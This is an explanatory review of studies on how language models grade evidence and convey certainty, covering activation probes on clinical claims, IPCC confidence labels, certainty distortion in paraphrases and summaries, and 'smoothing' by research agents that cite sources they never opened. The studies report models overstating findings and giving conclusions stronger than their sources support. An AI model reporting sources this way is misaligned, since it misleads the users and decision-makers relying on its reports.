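The largest test of this kind is Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*. It used 20,611 graded claims from four sources, converted to a single four-level scale:

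| Source | Basis of the grade | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials | A program's score for one trial's risk of bias | 0 | 4,970 | 9,945 | 4,955 |
| Overturned practices from Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Apparent support before the trial that overturned them | 395 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | The panel's finding | 106 | 68 | 50 | 0 |
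| US Preventive Services Task Force | The panel's letter grade | 12 | 35 | 7 | 68 |

Tayebi Arasteh gave the claims to 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Some were general models, some had extra medical training, and others were trained to reason step by step.

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Tayebi Arasteh recorded the list for the last piece of each claim and trained a linear classifier to predict the grade from it. For each grade g, the classifier calculates a score:

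score(g) = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ

The activations are a₁ to aₘ, and the classifier learns b and the weights w₁ to wₘ separately for each grade. It predicts the grade with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. Because a linear classifier only multiplies the activations by weights and adds the results, it can succeed only if the activations already contain something that correlates with the grade in a fairly simple way.

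Tayebi Arasteh trained the classifiers on 14,425 claims and tested them on another 3,093. Tayebi Arasteh also asked each model to state the grade of every test claim, first without examples and then with eight. The results without examples exclude six models because they almost always gave the same grade or didn't follow the format.

The median classifier chose the right grade for 47% of the test claims. The median model's stated grades were right for about 22%, with or without examples, compared with 25% for picking among the four grades at random.

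### Do the models know the grade?

The accuracy figures are weak support for the claim that the models have information about the strength of evidence that their stated grades don't reflect. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were graded "low", so answering "low" every time would score 48.5%. Only three of the 22 classifiers beat that by more than half a percentage point. A model that always answered "low" would have been dropped from the comparison as uninformative, even though it would have scored higher than the median classifier.

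Measures that don't reward choosing the same grade most of the time still show a difference. The classifiers' scores had a median correlation of 0.34 with the grades, while the correlation for stated grades was −0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them. So the activations contained some information about the grades, but the stated grades contained almost none.

However, much of that information was already in the wording of the claims. Tayebi Arasteh trained another classifier on only the words and letter sequences in each claim. The comparison used AUROC, which here is roughly the chance that a claim with a given grade gets a higher score for that grade than a claim without it. Random guessing would score 50%. The word-based classifier scored 78.9%, and the median classifier using activations scored 71.8%. Adding activations to the word-based classifier didn't improve it for any of the 22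 models.

A claim's wording can reveal its grade because it can show which source the claim came from. Entries for overturned practices have a median length of 130 words, against 9 for the US task force's claims, and they make up 77% of the claims graded "high". When Tayebi Arasteh looked within a single source, the median AUROC fell to 59.9%.

The classifiers also failed on unfamiliar grading schemes. After training on two of the three schemes, they scored a median of 52.0% on the third, slightly below the 53.1% they got with shuffled labels. On unfamiliar medical topics the median was 58.0%, but results ranged from 38.7% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores came from topics whose claims shared a source and a pattern of grades.

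Among six Qwen3 models, the smallest had the highest AUROC, at 75.7%. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 70.4% and the 32-billion one 72.5%. Larger models might be expected to score higher if the activations reflected an understanding of evidence. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models stay closer to the surface wording, which a linear classifier can easily read. Larger models also tend to have longer lists of activations, which make it easier for a classifier to learn chance patterns in its training claims. Under either explanation, a larger model could understand evidence better than its score suggests.

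A classifier trained on thousands of these grades also has an unfair advantage over a model that has seen eight at most, because it can learn patterns specific to this collection, such as how rarely a short trial result is graded "high". Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that better prompts or some training might narrow the gap. For now, the safer conclusion is that the wording of these claims helps predict their grades, and that the models didn't use it when asked.

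### Grades that a claim doesn't reveal

The grades the models stated were almost unrelated to the assigned ones, but this may reflect the assigned grades as much as the models. About 96% of the assigned grades came from Trialstreamer, where a program estimated each trial's risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh graded the top quarter of trials "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low", so a trial's grade depends on how the other trials scored. Fixed cut-offs would have put nearly all the trials in one grade, because most had good scores.

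The claims usually give only a trial's finding. One example, graded "very low", is that polished surfaces were "insignificantly" rougher than glazed ones. Even a specialist couldn't tell from this how well the researchers had run the trial.

A model may also have considered all the known evidence for a claim, which is more sensible than the grading in the answer key. Suppose a badly run trial finds that aspirin lowers fever. A model that grades the evidence for this claim as "high", because of everything else known about aspirin, is right, but the test would mark it wrong because no Trialstreamer claim can be "high".

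The overturned practices have the opposite problem. One entry describes a trial in rural Sri Lanka in which lockable pesticide containers failed to reduce self-poisoning, and calls the result a reversal. Its assigned grade is "high", which is meant to describe the earlier belief that the containers worked. A model that answers "very low" for the containers has interpreted the entry correctly, even though its answer doesn't match the grade. Many of these practices also never had strong evidence, even before they were overturned.

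The US task force's grades come closest to what a reader would want from a model, but they cover only 122 of the 20,611 claims. Some of those are hardly claims, such as "Screening for syphilis infection during pregnancy". The conversion also gives "very low" both to services the panel recommends against and to services with insufficient evidence, so it hides the difference between a rejected claim and a speculative one.

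### Truth and weak claims

Tayebi Arasteh also checked whether the classifiers were really detecting truth. In the main collection, grade and truth are closely linked, and the direction in the activations that tracked grade also predicted truth with an AUROC of 84.2%. A second set had equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade. Most of its low-grade claims came in opposite pairs, such as "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo" and the same sentence with "decreases". In this set the grade direction predicted truth only 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

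This may be weaker evidence than it looks that the models represent evidence strength separately from truth. Nearly all the low-grade claims in the balanced set came from one source with a standard sentence pattern, and the high-grade claims came from others. The classifiers separated the two grades with an AUROC of 99.9%, probably by recognising the source. The test may therefore show only that a claim's source didn't reveal whether it was true, which the set was designed to ensure.

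The proposed practical use is a warning flag. Tayebi Arasteh trained classifiers to separate weak claims, those graded "low" or "very low", from the rest, and a weak claim got a higher warning score than a stronger one about 69% of the time. The classifiers' median accuracy was 70.6%, but 72.9% of the test claims were weak, so flagging every claim would have been slightly more accurate. The scores could still help a reviewer who has time to check only some claims, though a plain text classifier works about as well. The classifiers also didn't carry over to other grading schemes, so someone would have to retrain and test the flag on the kind of claims it was meant for.

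The study didn't include closed models, such as those from OpenAI or Anthropic. Outsiders can't see these models' activations, but they can ask the models for a grade, and other researchers have done so.

### Climate statements

The IPCC's reports provide a better set of labels, because scientists base each one on evidence and agreement. In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences that end with a label from "low confidence" to "very high confidence". They removed the labels from 300 of them and asked models to restore the labels. They repeated the test with newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), and *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025) tried four OpenAI models on the same collection.

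| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Three non-experts | 36.2% |
| A keyword program written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
| GPT-4, with four examples | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| Best of the four OpenAI models in *LLMs Performance Evaluation* | 51.3% |
| RoBERTa, a small model trained on the other sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

The models' labels were somewhat informative, but they differed too little between strong and weak claims. In the 2023 test, Lacombe and colleagues found that when the scientists' confidence rose by one level, GPT-4's average rating rose by only about a third of a level. GPT-4 overrated statements the scientists had rated low or medium confidence. Because its ratings were only slightly too high overall, it must also have underrated some of the stronger statements.

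Wording matters here too, since the program that o3 wrote looked for words such as "suggest", which it took as a sign of medium confidence, and did better than the three non-experts. Memory of a report may also help. GPT-3.5's ratings followed the scientists' more than twice as closely on a report published before its training data ended as on two later ones, though the later reports also covered different subjects.

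The IPCC publishes these sentences with their labels attached, so a model with web search could find the answer without assessing the evidence. The web search result is therefore much weaker support than it looks for Lacombe and colleagues' conclusion that models mainly lack access to the right evidence. Copying an expert panel's label is a good strategy for a research agent when a label exists, but it reveals little about how the agent would grade a claim that no panel has assessed.

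Lacombe and colleagues also argue that longer reasoning makes models worse at this task. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 41.7% right without reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with a moderate amount and 41.7% with the most allowed. Its overconfidence also grew between no reasoning and a moderate amount. These results are a reason not to count on reasoning to fix the labels. But the claim that reasoning "consistently impairs" them is too strong, because the model was as accurate with the most reasoning as with none.

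No one has tested climate scientists on the same sentences. Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that even experts might do badly, so a score of 50% may be better than it sounds.

### Medical reviews and guidelines

Wang and Chen tested GPT-5, a closed model released in August 2025, on questions drawn from 8,533 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They gave the model only the question. Its rating of the evidence quality, on a five-level scale, matched the review's 38.8% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Another model, GPT-4o, extracted the reference labels from the reviews' abstracts, and some were wrong. In a manual check of 100 questions and answers, 86 were fully consistent with the source.

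GPT-5 could also answer each question with "yes", "no" or "no evidence". It found only 37% of the 1,054 cases labelled "no evidence", and only 30% of its own "no evidence" answers were correct. Those percentages imply that it gave the answer about 1,300 times, which was often enough, but mostly to the wrong questions. Its "no evidence" answers were still informative, because only about 12% of all the questions had that label. Wang and Chen instead take the two percentages as a sign that the model admits uncertainty too rarely.

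A model scored the quality of evidence behind American Heart Association recommendations in roughly the right order. Its scores averaged just over 4.1 out of 5 for the best evidence and between 3.6 and 3.8 for limited data or expert opinion, so it made the differences look small, as it did with the climate statements. The recommendations' wording may have helped the model, since phrases such as "is reasonable" suggest how strong each recommendation is.

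These closed models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. All the tests prompt the model for a label directly. A model could choose the right label from a list and still state the same claim without hedging in a report.

### Grading with the studies at hand

A research agent can read studies before grading them instead of relying on memory. Grading includes judging whether each trial's design could have biased its result. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models matched Cochrane's overall judgements 57.5% of the time for the effect of being assigned a treatment and 70% for the effect of adhering to it. They matched the study's own reviewers 65% and 70% of the time, respectively.

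Experts don't always agree on such judgements either. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) gave models and specialists the same papers on microbes and cancer. On multiple-choice questions, the specialists' agreement with each other was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The study counted a model as expert-level if adding its answers didn't reduce the group's agreement, but an unreliable model can pass that test when agreement is this poor.

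Systematic reviews offer a firmer comparison, because each must combine its studies into a conclusion. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 such reviews. Most of the models were overconfident, and all were less sceptical of low-quality findings than the human experts. Neither larger size nor reasoning training reliably helped. An agent that finds and reads the right trials can therefore still give a weak one too much weight.

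## Certainty added in summaries, rewrites and research reports

A model that grades evidence badly could still report a claim correctly by copying a careful author's qualifications. If the original sentence is "Reed beds may reduce run-off in shallow lakes", a summary only has to keep "may" and "in shallow lakes". Researchers test whether models do this by comparing their rewrites and summaries with the original text. A research agent has a harder task because it must draw its own conclusion from many documents, so the test is whether those documents together support that conclusion.

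### Certainty distortion in single sentences

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define certainty distortion as the share of a model's outputs that sound more or less certain than the original. If c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, the change between an original o and its rewrite r is

δ = c(r) − c(o)

and the distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. Suppose a model rewrites 100 sentences, and 30 become surer, 15 become less sure and 55 stay the same. Its distortion rate is 45%, and it raises certainty twice as often as it lowers it.

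Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to judge which version of each text stated its main finding with more certainty, if either did, rather than measuring c for each text. They didn't tell the model which version was the original. They ran each comparison twice, once in each order, and counted a pair as unchanged if the model chose a different version each time.

Five models paraphrased 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. They also rewrote the scientific sentences in the style of *The New York Times* and the radiology sentences for patients. In one radiology report, a lung disease was one of several possible explanations for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

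| Model | Average distortion | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 30.0% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.5% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.7% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.4% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

On both kinds of text, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama 3.3 70B changed certainty most often but had no bias towards overstatement, and in radiology text it mostly made sentences less certain.

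The news versions changed most. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini often switched to phrases such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept "We find". Journalists write this way too, so the models may partly be following the genre. But the same judge found a change from the scientific sentence in 24% of news versions written by people, compared with 44% to 75% of those written by the models. This comparison is rough because the journalists may have had different information and aims. Genre also can't explain why the models changed certainty in 38% to 64% of plain paraphrases of scientific findings.

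People often disagree about which of two texts sounds more certain. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to compare 240 pairs, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge's ratings correlated better with the raters' average opinion (0.47) than a typical rater's did (0.34). The judge is therefore a fair guide to how certain a text sounds to readers on average, but many readers might see no change in a particular rewrite that it flagged.

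A judge that flags trivial differences would also raise every model's distortion rate. The imbalance between increases and decreases in certainty is stronger evidence, because random errors would push the ratio towards 1. GPT-5.4 nano's low rate needs some caution because the judge belongs to the same model family.

The rewrites also brought strong and weak claims closer together in certainty. On the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences sound more certain and 20% to 50% of the most certain ones sound less certain. Some of this is unavoidable, because a sentence that already sounds certain can hardly become more so. Even so, someone who reads only the rewrites is less likely to be able to tell the tentative findings from the firm ones.

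### Repeated rewriting, larger models and stricter prompts

A finding may pass through several models before it reaches a reader. For example, a press officer may use one to shorten a paper into a press release, a news site may use another to rewrite the release, and a research agent may then summarise the news story. To imitate such a chain, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times.

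For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase, but radiology sentences kept gaining certainty with further paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5's versions expressed more certainty than the original in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share expressing less certainty barely changed. The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedges and similar expressions per 100 words as the scientific findings did. Belem and colleagues suggest that this may have left the models more to remove at each step, but they didn't test that explanation.

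Larger models distorted certainty less only in some families. On news rewriting, the distortion rate fell from 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, but it was 44% for GPT-5.4 nano and 46% for the full GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in only 15% of its news versions, so it must have lowered it in 31%. A reader who discounted GPT-5.4's firm claims on the assumption that all models exaggerate would often correct in the wrong direction.

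Prompting the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty reduced average distortion from 51% to 40% for scientific paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news versions. Adding the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. This removed the average bias, but about four in ten rewrites still sounded either more certain or less certain than the original.

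The tilt toward added certainty was stronger in whole documents than in sentences. When the models paraphrased, simplified or summarised 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, raising it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This evidence is weaker than the sentence results because Belem and colleagues haven't checked the document-level judging against human ratings.

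### From "patients in this trial" to "patients"

A summary can also overstate a finding by widening its scope, without removing a "may" or adding a "clearly". One common way is to turn a result into a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no word such as "some" or "most". "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is a generic about a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs. It leaves out which patients benefit and how many. A count of hedges and boosters would miss the change from "reduced heart attacks among the patients in this trial" to "reduces heart attacks", because neither version contains any.

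Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most summarised abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarised full medical articles. A text counted as generalised if any of its conclusions was a generic claim, used the present tense or recommended an action. In one abstract, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the condition, leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks and the result on body mass.

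Across all ten models, the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were twice those for the original abstract. For full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those that specialists had written of the same 100 articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles, but the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. University press offices might have done worse than the specialists because they have more reason to promote a finding.

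Many of these results come from changes in tense. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a generalised conclusion equals the number that changed past tense to present, for every model and prompt. Some of these changes look harmless. One abstract said that shedding of a herpes virus "was frequent" after a first infection, and a summary that said it "is common" counted as an overgeneralisation. Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the original text and didn't assess whether the broader conclusion was justified, so their figures measure how often models broaden a claim, not how often they make a false one.

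Putting a conclusion in the past tense does make readers apply it less widely, though, at least as much as hedging does. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate 18 research conclusions, each as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. On a five-point scale of how widely a conclusion applies, past-tense versions scored 0.36 lower than generics and hedged versions scored 0.30 lower.

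Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated generic claims as applying less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them as applying more widely than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points. So a scientist may write "statins reduce cardiovascular events" for colleagues who will infer its limits, while a member of the public may read it as a claim about nearly everyone.

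Peters and colleagues then asked which wording best reports a statistically significant result of medium size. Among the people, 6% chose a plain generic and 64% chose "This study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy to understand. This fits the habit of replacing qualified claims with generics, although a model's survey answers are only indirect evidence of how it writes. DeepSeek, like the people, mostly chose "This study suggests", but an earlier version often broadened claims in its summaries.

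### Asking for accuracy

An obvious remedy is to ask for an accurate summary. Peters and Chin-Yee tried this by telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies, and most of them broadened their conclusions more often. The table gives the share of texts with a generalised conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts:

| | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
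| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Across the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested this way, the request nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. They compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they haven't tested the idea. A simpler explanation is that the request may have produced longer summaries. A summary counted if it contained even one generalised conclusion, so longer summaries had more chances to include one.

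The two teams also disagree about randomness. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower when the software chose words with almost no randomness, and they recommend that setting. Belem and colleagues found that removing randomness increased certainty distortion in all their models. The teams tested different models and measured different things. A summary that keeps the word "suggests" can still overgeneralise by dropping the limits on who was studied. Relying on this setting to prevent overstatement would be unwise until someone has measured both effects on the same models.

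Peters and Chin-Yee also found that most of the newer models they tested broadened claims more than the older ones did. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the result isn't evidence about current models.

### When the model sees only the abstract

Paywalls and copyright can leave a model with only a paper's abstract, which is often the most confidently worded part. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* used GPT-OSS 120B, a language model, to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly 14,149 articles from eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six journals the average was lowest for the discussion, where researchers usually set out the limits of their findings. The exceptions were the humanities and social science journals.

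A summary could therefore match an abstract's level of certainty exactly and still sound surer than the researchers did later in the paper. How often this happens is unknown, because the study didn't examine any summaries. It also used only one model and one publisher.

### Scoring conclusions drawn from many documents

Research agents can report each source faithfully and still draw a more decisive conclusion than the sources jointly support. This error is called smoothing. Suppose a report cites all four reed-bed trials, only two of which were successful, and concludes that reed beds keep run-off out of lakes. A tool that checks whether a citation supports the sentence would accept the two successful trials and might never check the other two.

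Singha Roy and colleagues built a procedure called SmoothScore to detect this. It has four main steps:

1. A model, GPT-5-mini, picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any hedges and limits attached to them.
2. It reads every document the report cites, once for passages that support a conclusion and once for passages that limit or contradict it.
3. It groups the passages by topic, so that findings on the same point can be compared.
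4. A larger model, GPT-5, scores the conclusion by the smallest change that would make it fit the passages.

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope or the certainty |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues call a conclusion materially smoothed if it scores 3 or more, and severely smoothed if it scores 4 or 5. The reed-bed conclusion would probably get a 3 or a 4, because half the trials found no reduction.

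SmoothScore measures only whether a conclusion fits the documents that the report cites, not whether the conclusion should be labelled "established". An agent that cited just the two successful trials could score 1 for the same sentence, and a claim that specialists accept could score badly if the agent cited narrow studies.

### Results for seven research agents

Singha Roy and colleagues gave seven agents 125 open-ended questions from four benchmarks. Four of the agents are models with web search: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The others are Gemini Deep Research and two open-source agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. The ranges below cover all four benchmarks, except in the last column, which covers only ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research.

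| Agent | Materially smoothed (3–5) | Severely smoothed (4–5) | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 28% |
| Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 19% |
| Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | under 1% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 74% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | unknown |

Every agent materially smoothed more than 22% of its conclusions on every benchmark. Singha Roy and colleagues chose questions that require synthesizing many sources, keeping only 35 of the 167 candidates in two of the benchmarks. Agents would presumably do better on simple factual requests.

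Gemini's reports were the longest and cited the most documents, about 39 each on ResearcherBench compared with 9 for Luna. Among reports by the same agent, those that cited more documents scored hardly any worse on average, even though there was more text to search for contrary passages. The way Gemini writes its conclusions probably affects its scores more than the number of documents it cites.

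### Checking the judge

The percentages depend heavily on GPT-5's judgement, and the human check on it was small. Two members of the team scored 73 conclusions from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini without knowing which agent had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time, and GPT-5 matched one of them about as often, at 56%. Most of the differences were a single point.

A one-point difference in score can still decide whether a conclusion counts as materially smoothed. When GPT-5 gave a conclusion a score of 3 or more, the person it was compared with did so only 62% of the time. A fair number of the flagged conclusions are therefore open to dispute, but the true rates aren't necessarily 38% lower, because GPT-5 may also have missed conclusions that the person would have flagged.

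GPT-5 also scored the agents further apart than the person did. The person's average scores were 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, while GPT-5's were 1.71 and 3.04. Other judge models gave much worse scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Luna an average of 2.88, which is higher than the person's average for Gemini. But all the judges put the three agents in the same order, with Luna best and Gemini worst. This ranking is therefore much better supported than figures such as 93%. The check also gives some reassurance that GPT-5 wasn't favouring a model from its own developer.

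The two scorers belonged to the team that designed the measure, and nobody checked the scores for the other four agents. An independent panel scoring more conclusions from all seven agents would give a better estimate of the true rates.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested separately whether the passages they collected were relevant. They gave the passages to Luna and Sonnet 5 and asked them to revise their reports, which a model then scored against expert-written criteria. Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when the agents revised without extra material. The passages contained useful information that the first drafts lacked, though this doesn't show that the search found everything relevant.

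### Three ways to overstate a set of sources

Some of the smoothed conclusions combined findings that no source had tested together. Singha Roy and colleagues call this unsupported composition. One report recommended three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run and concluded that together they would let a model grow very large without slowing down. The sources supported each technique in particular settings, but no source tested all three together, and each technique adds some overhead.

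Scope expansion means leaving out the conditions under which a result holds. One report claimed that image models built on self-attention, the mechanism behind most language models, need far fewer parameters than competing models. According to the sources, some of these models needed less computation to train in particular comparisons, but they often had as many parameters or more.

Premature closure means describing an open problem as if it were settled. Hospitals can train a shared model without pooling their patients' records, but the model performs worse when the hospitals' data differ. One report said that a technique "fundamentally resolves" this problem. The sources showed that the technique helps, but that performance still falls as the data become less alike.

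Deleting boosters would help only with premature closure. A conclusion can contain a hedge and still be smoothed. Luna wrote that one way of building systems that handle both images and text "appears more promising" than another. The judge gave this a 4 because several of the cited papers favoured the rival approach or a mixture of the two. The hedge "appears" does not tell the reader that the sources disagree.

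Luna had been asked which approach was more promising. Singha Roy and colleagues think such questions make smoothing worse, because an agent that has to pick a winner may leave out whatever counts against its choice. They cite earlier work that found agents also gave one-sided answers to debate questions. They don't report how common each pattern was, or compare answers to the same question with and without a request to choose.

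### What the agents had read

An agent may leave out a qualification because it never saw it. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. About two-thirds of each agent's reports cited no page that the agent had opened. Luna worked mostly from search extracts, which were typically 585 characters long, or about a short paragraph. An extract that short may well include a paper's main result but not the paragraph on its limits.

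Sonnet 5's figure is less certain because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form. Singha Roy and colleagues could count only the pages the agent fetched in full and couldn't tell how much text it saw in the search results, so Sonnet 5 may have read much more than the 2% figure reflects.

Opening pages isn't enough by itself, either, since QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited and still smoothed more than half of its conclusions. A separate model reads each page and passes QUEST only the parts relevant to its search, which could easily leave out contrary findings.

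### Giving agents the full text and clear instructions

To find out whether reading would help, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 of the ResearcherBench questions again. In some runs they turned off web search and supplied the full text of every document that the agent's first report had cited. In some they added instructions to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive language only where the sources warranted it. The table gives the share of conclusions that were materially smoothed:

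| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each change alone had a modest effect, but together they removed more than half of the material smoothing. This makes sense because an agent can't report a disagreement it hasn't read about, and may still leave out one it has read about unless asked to include it.

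The instructions were also much more specific than the request for accuracy that backfired on earlier models. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" does not tell a model that changing "reduced" to "reduces" might count as one. The two studies' models and tasks differ too much to show that specificity explains the different results, but specific instructions are easy to try.

Singha Roy and colleagues say that the main message of a conclusion often survived and only its strength changed. In their own example, however, the advice changed as well. The example concerns AI systems that must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The report written from web search said that such a system should protect what it has learned with soft limits and not by permanently freezing parts of itself. The version written from the full documents, with the instructions, corrected this advice and listed freezing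 as one of several acceptable methods.

The improvement may look larger than it is, because the agents are instructed to do almost exactly what the judge rewards. SmoothScore penalises only conclusions that are too strong, so an agent that weakened every claim, including the well-supported ones, could also score well, even though its new hedges wouldn't reflect the evidence. The examples Singha Roy and colleagues publish mostly add specific conditions rather than just another "may", but they picked those examples by hand. A fuller test would also count the conclusions that became weaker than the documents justify.

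## False balance and manufactured consensus

An agent told to report disagreements can report too many, because a long enough search will find someone who disputes almost anything. False balance means presenting a well-settled question as if informed opinion were evenly divided, while manufactured consensus means presenting a disputed question as if informed people agreed. A council that reads a falsely balanced report on fertiliser may wait for scientists to resolve a debate that ended years ago. If the report presents a disputed claim about reed beds as agreed, the council may plant them along every shore.

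A report can create false balance or manufacture a consensus using only true sentences. "Some scientists question whether run-off causes blooms" is true even if only two do, but it can make the field look evenly divided. A report can also avoid smoothing by matching every document it cites, yet still manufacture a consensus because the agent found papers from only one side.

### Balance in newspapers

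False balance was a problem in journalism long before language models existed. A reporter who quotes one person from each side doesn't have to judge who is right. This works for an argument about taxes, but if 95 of 100 specialists accept a claim, quoting one person from each side makes the specialists look evenly divided. Boykoff and Boykoff made this complaint in *Balance as Bias*, their 2004 paper on coverage of global warming in the leading US newspapers.

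*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) cites that paper for the claim that false balance erodes the public's perception of a scientific consensus. The claim is plausible, but newspaper articles can only show how reporters framed the question. To measure the effect on readers, researchers have to give similar groups different versions of a story and ask each group how many scientists agree.

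### Questions of fact and questions of value

Giving opposing views equal treatment makes sense for questions of value, such as whether a town should spend its money on the lake or the library. Experiments can't settle these questions, and a model that pushed one answer on millions of users could have a great deal of influence. On questions of fact, equal treatment hides how well the evidence supports each view.

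Many questions mix empirical claims with value judgements. Whether a council should restrict fertiliser depends partly on whether run-off causes blooms, which is settled. It also depends on what the restriction would cost farmers, which someone has to estimate, and on how much a clear lake is worth compared with farm incomes, which is a value judgement. A good answer would treat both sides equally only on the last point. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong post, similarly proposes that models separate empirical claims from value judgements and make their advice conditional on what the user values, rather than presenting "both sides".

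Separating factual questions from policy questions helps, but people who oppose a policy often dispute the facts behind it as well, so they may see a model that calls those facts settled as taking the other side. A developer that wants everyone to regard its model as fair therefore has a reason to let it hedge on facts too.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants Claude models to behave. On political and social topics, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards giving balanced information, keep its political opinions to itself unless asked, and maintain "factual accuracy and comprehensiveness". Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

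This wording allows a model to state a settled fact without giving the other side equal space. The hard part is judging whether a consensus exists. Moral consensus is harder to identify than scientific consensus because it's unclear whose agreement counts. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

Users can also ask for one-sided answers. Anthropic's *Political even-handedness* says Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints on request, in terms that supporters of each view would recognise. The constitution lets businesses that build on Claude turn off balanced perspectives, for example in a debate practice tool.

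OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarises one of its principles as "Seek the truth together", under which models should avoid steering users with an agenda, while "defaulting to objectivity". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists two related rules from an earlier version, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level, so a user can override them.

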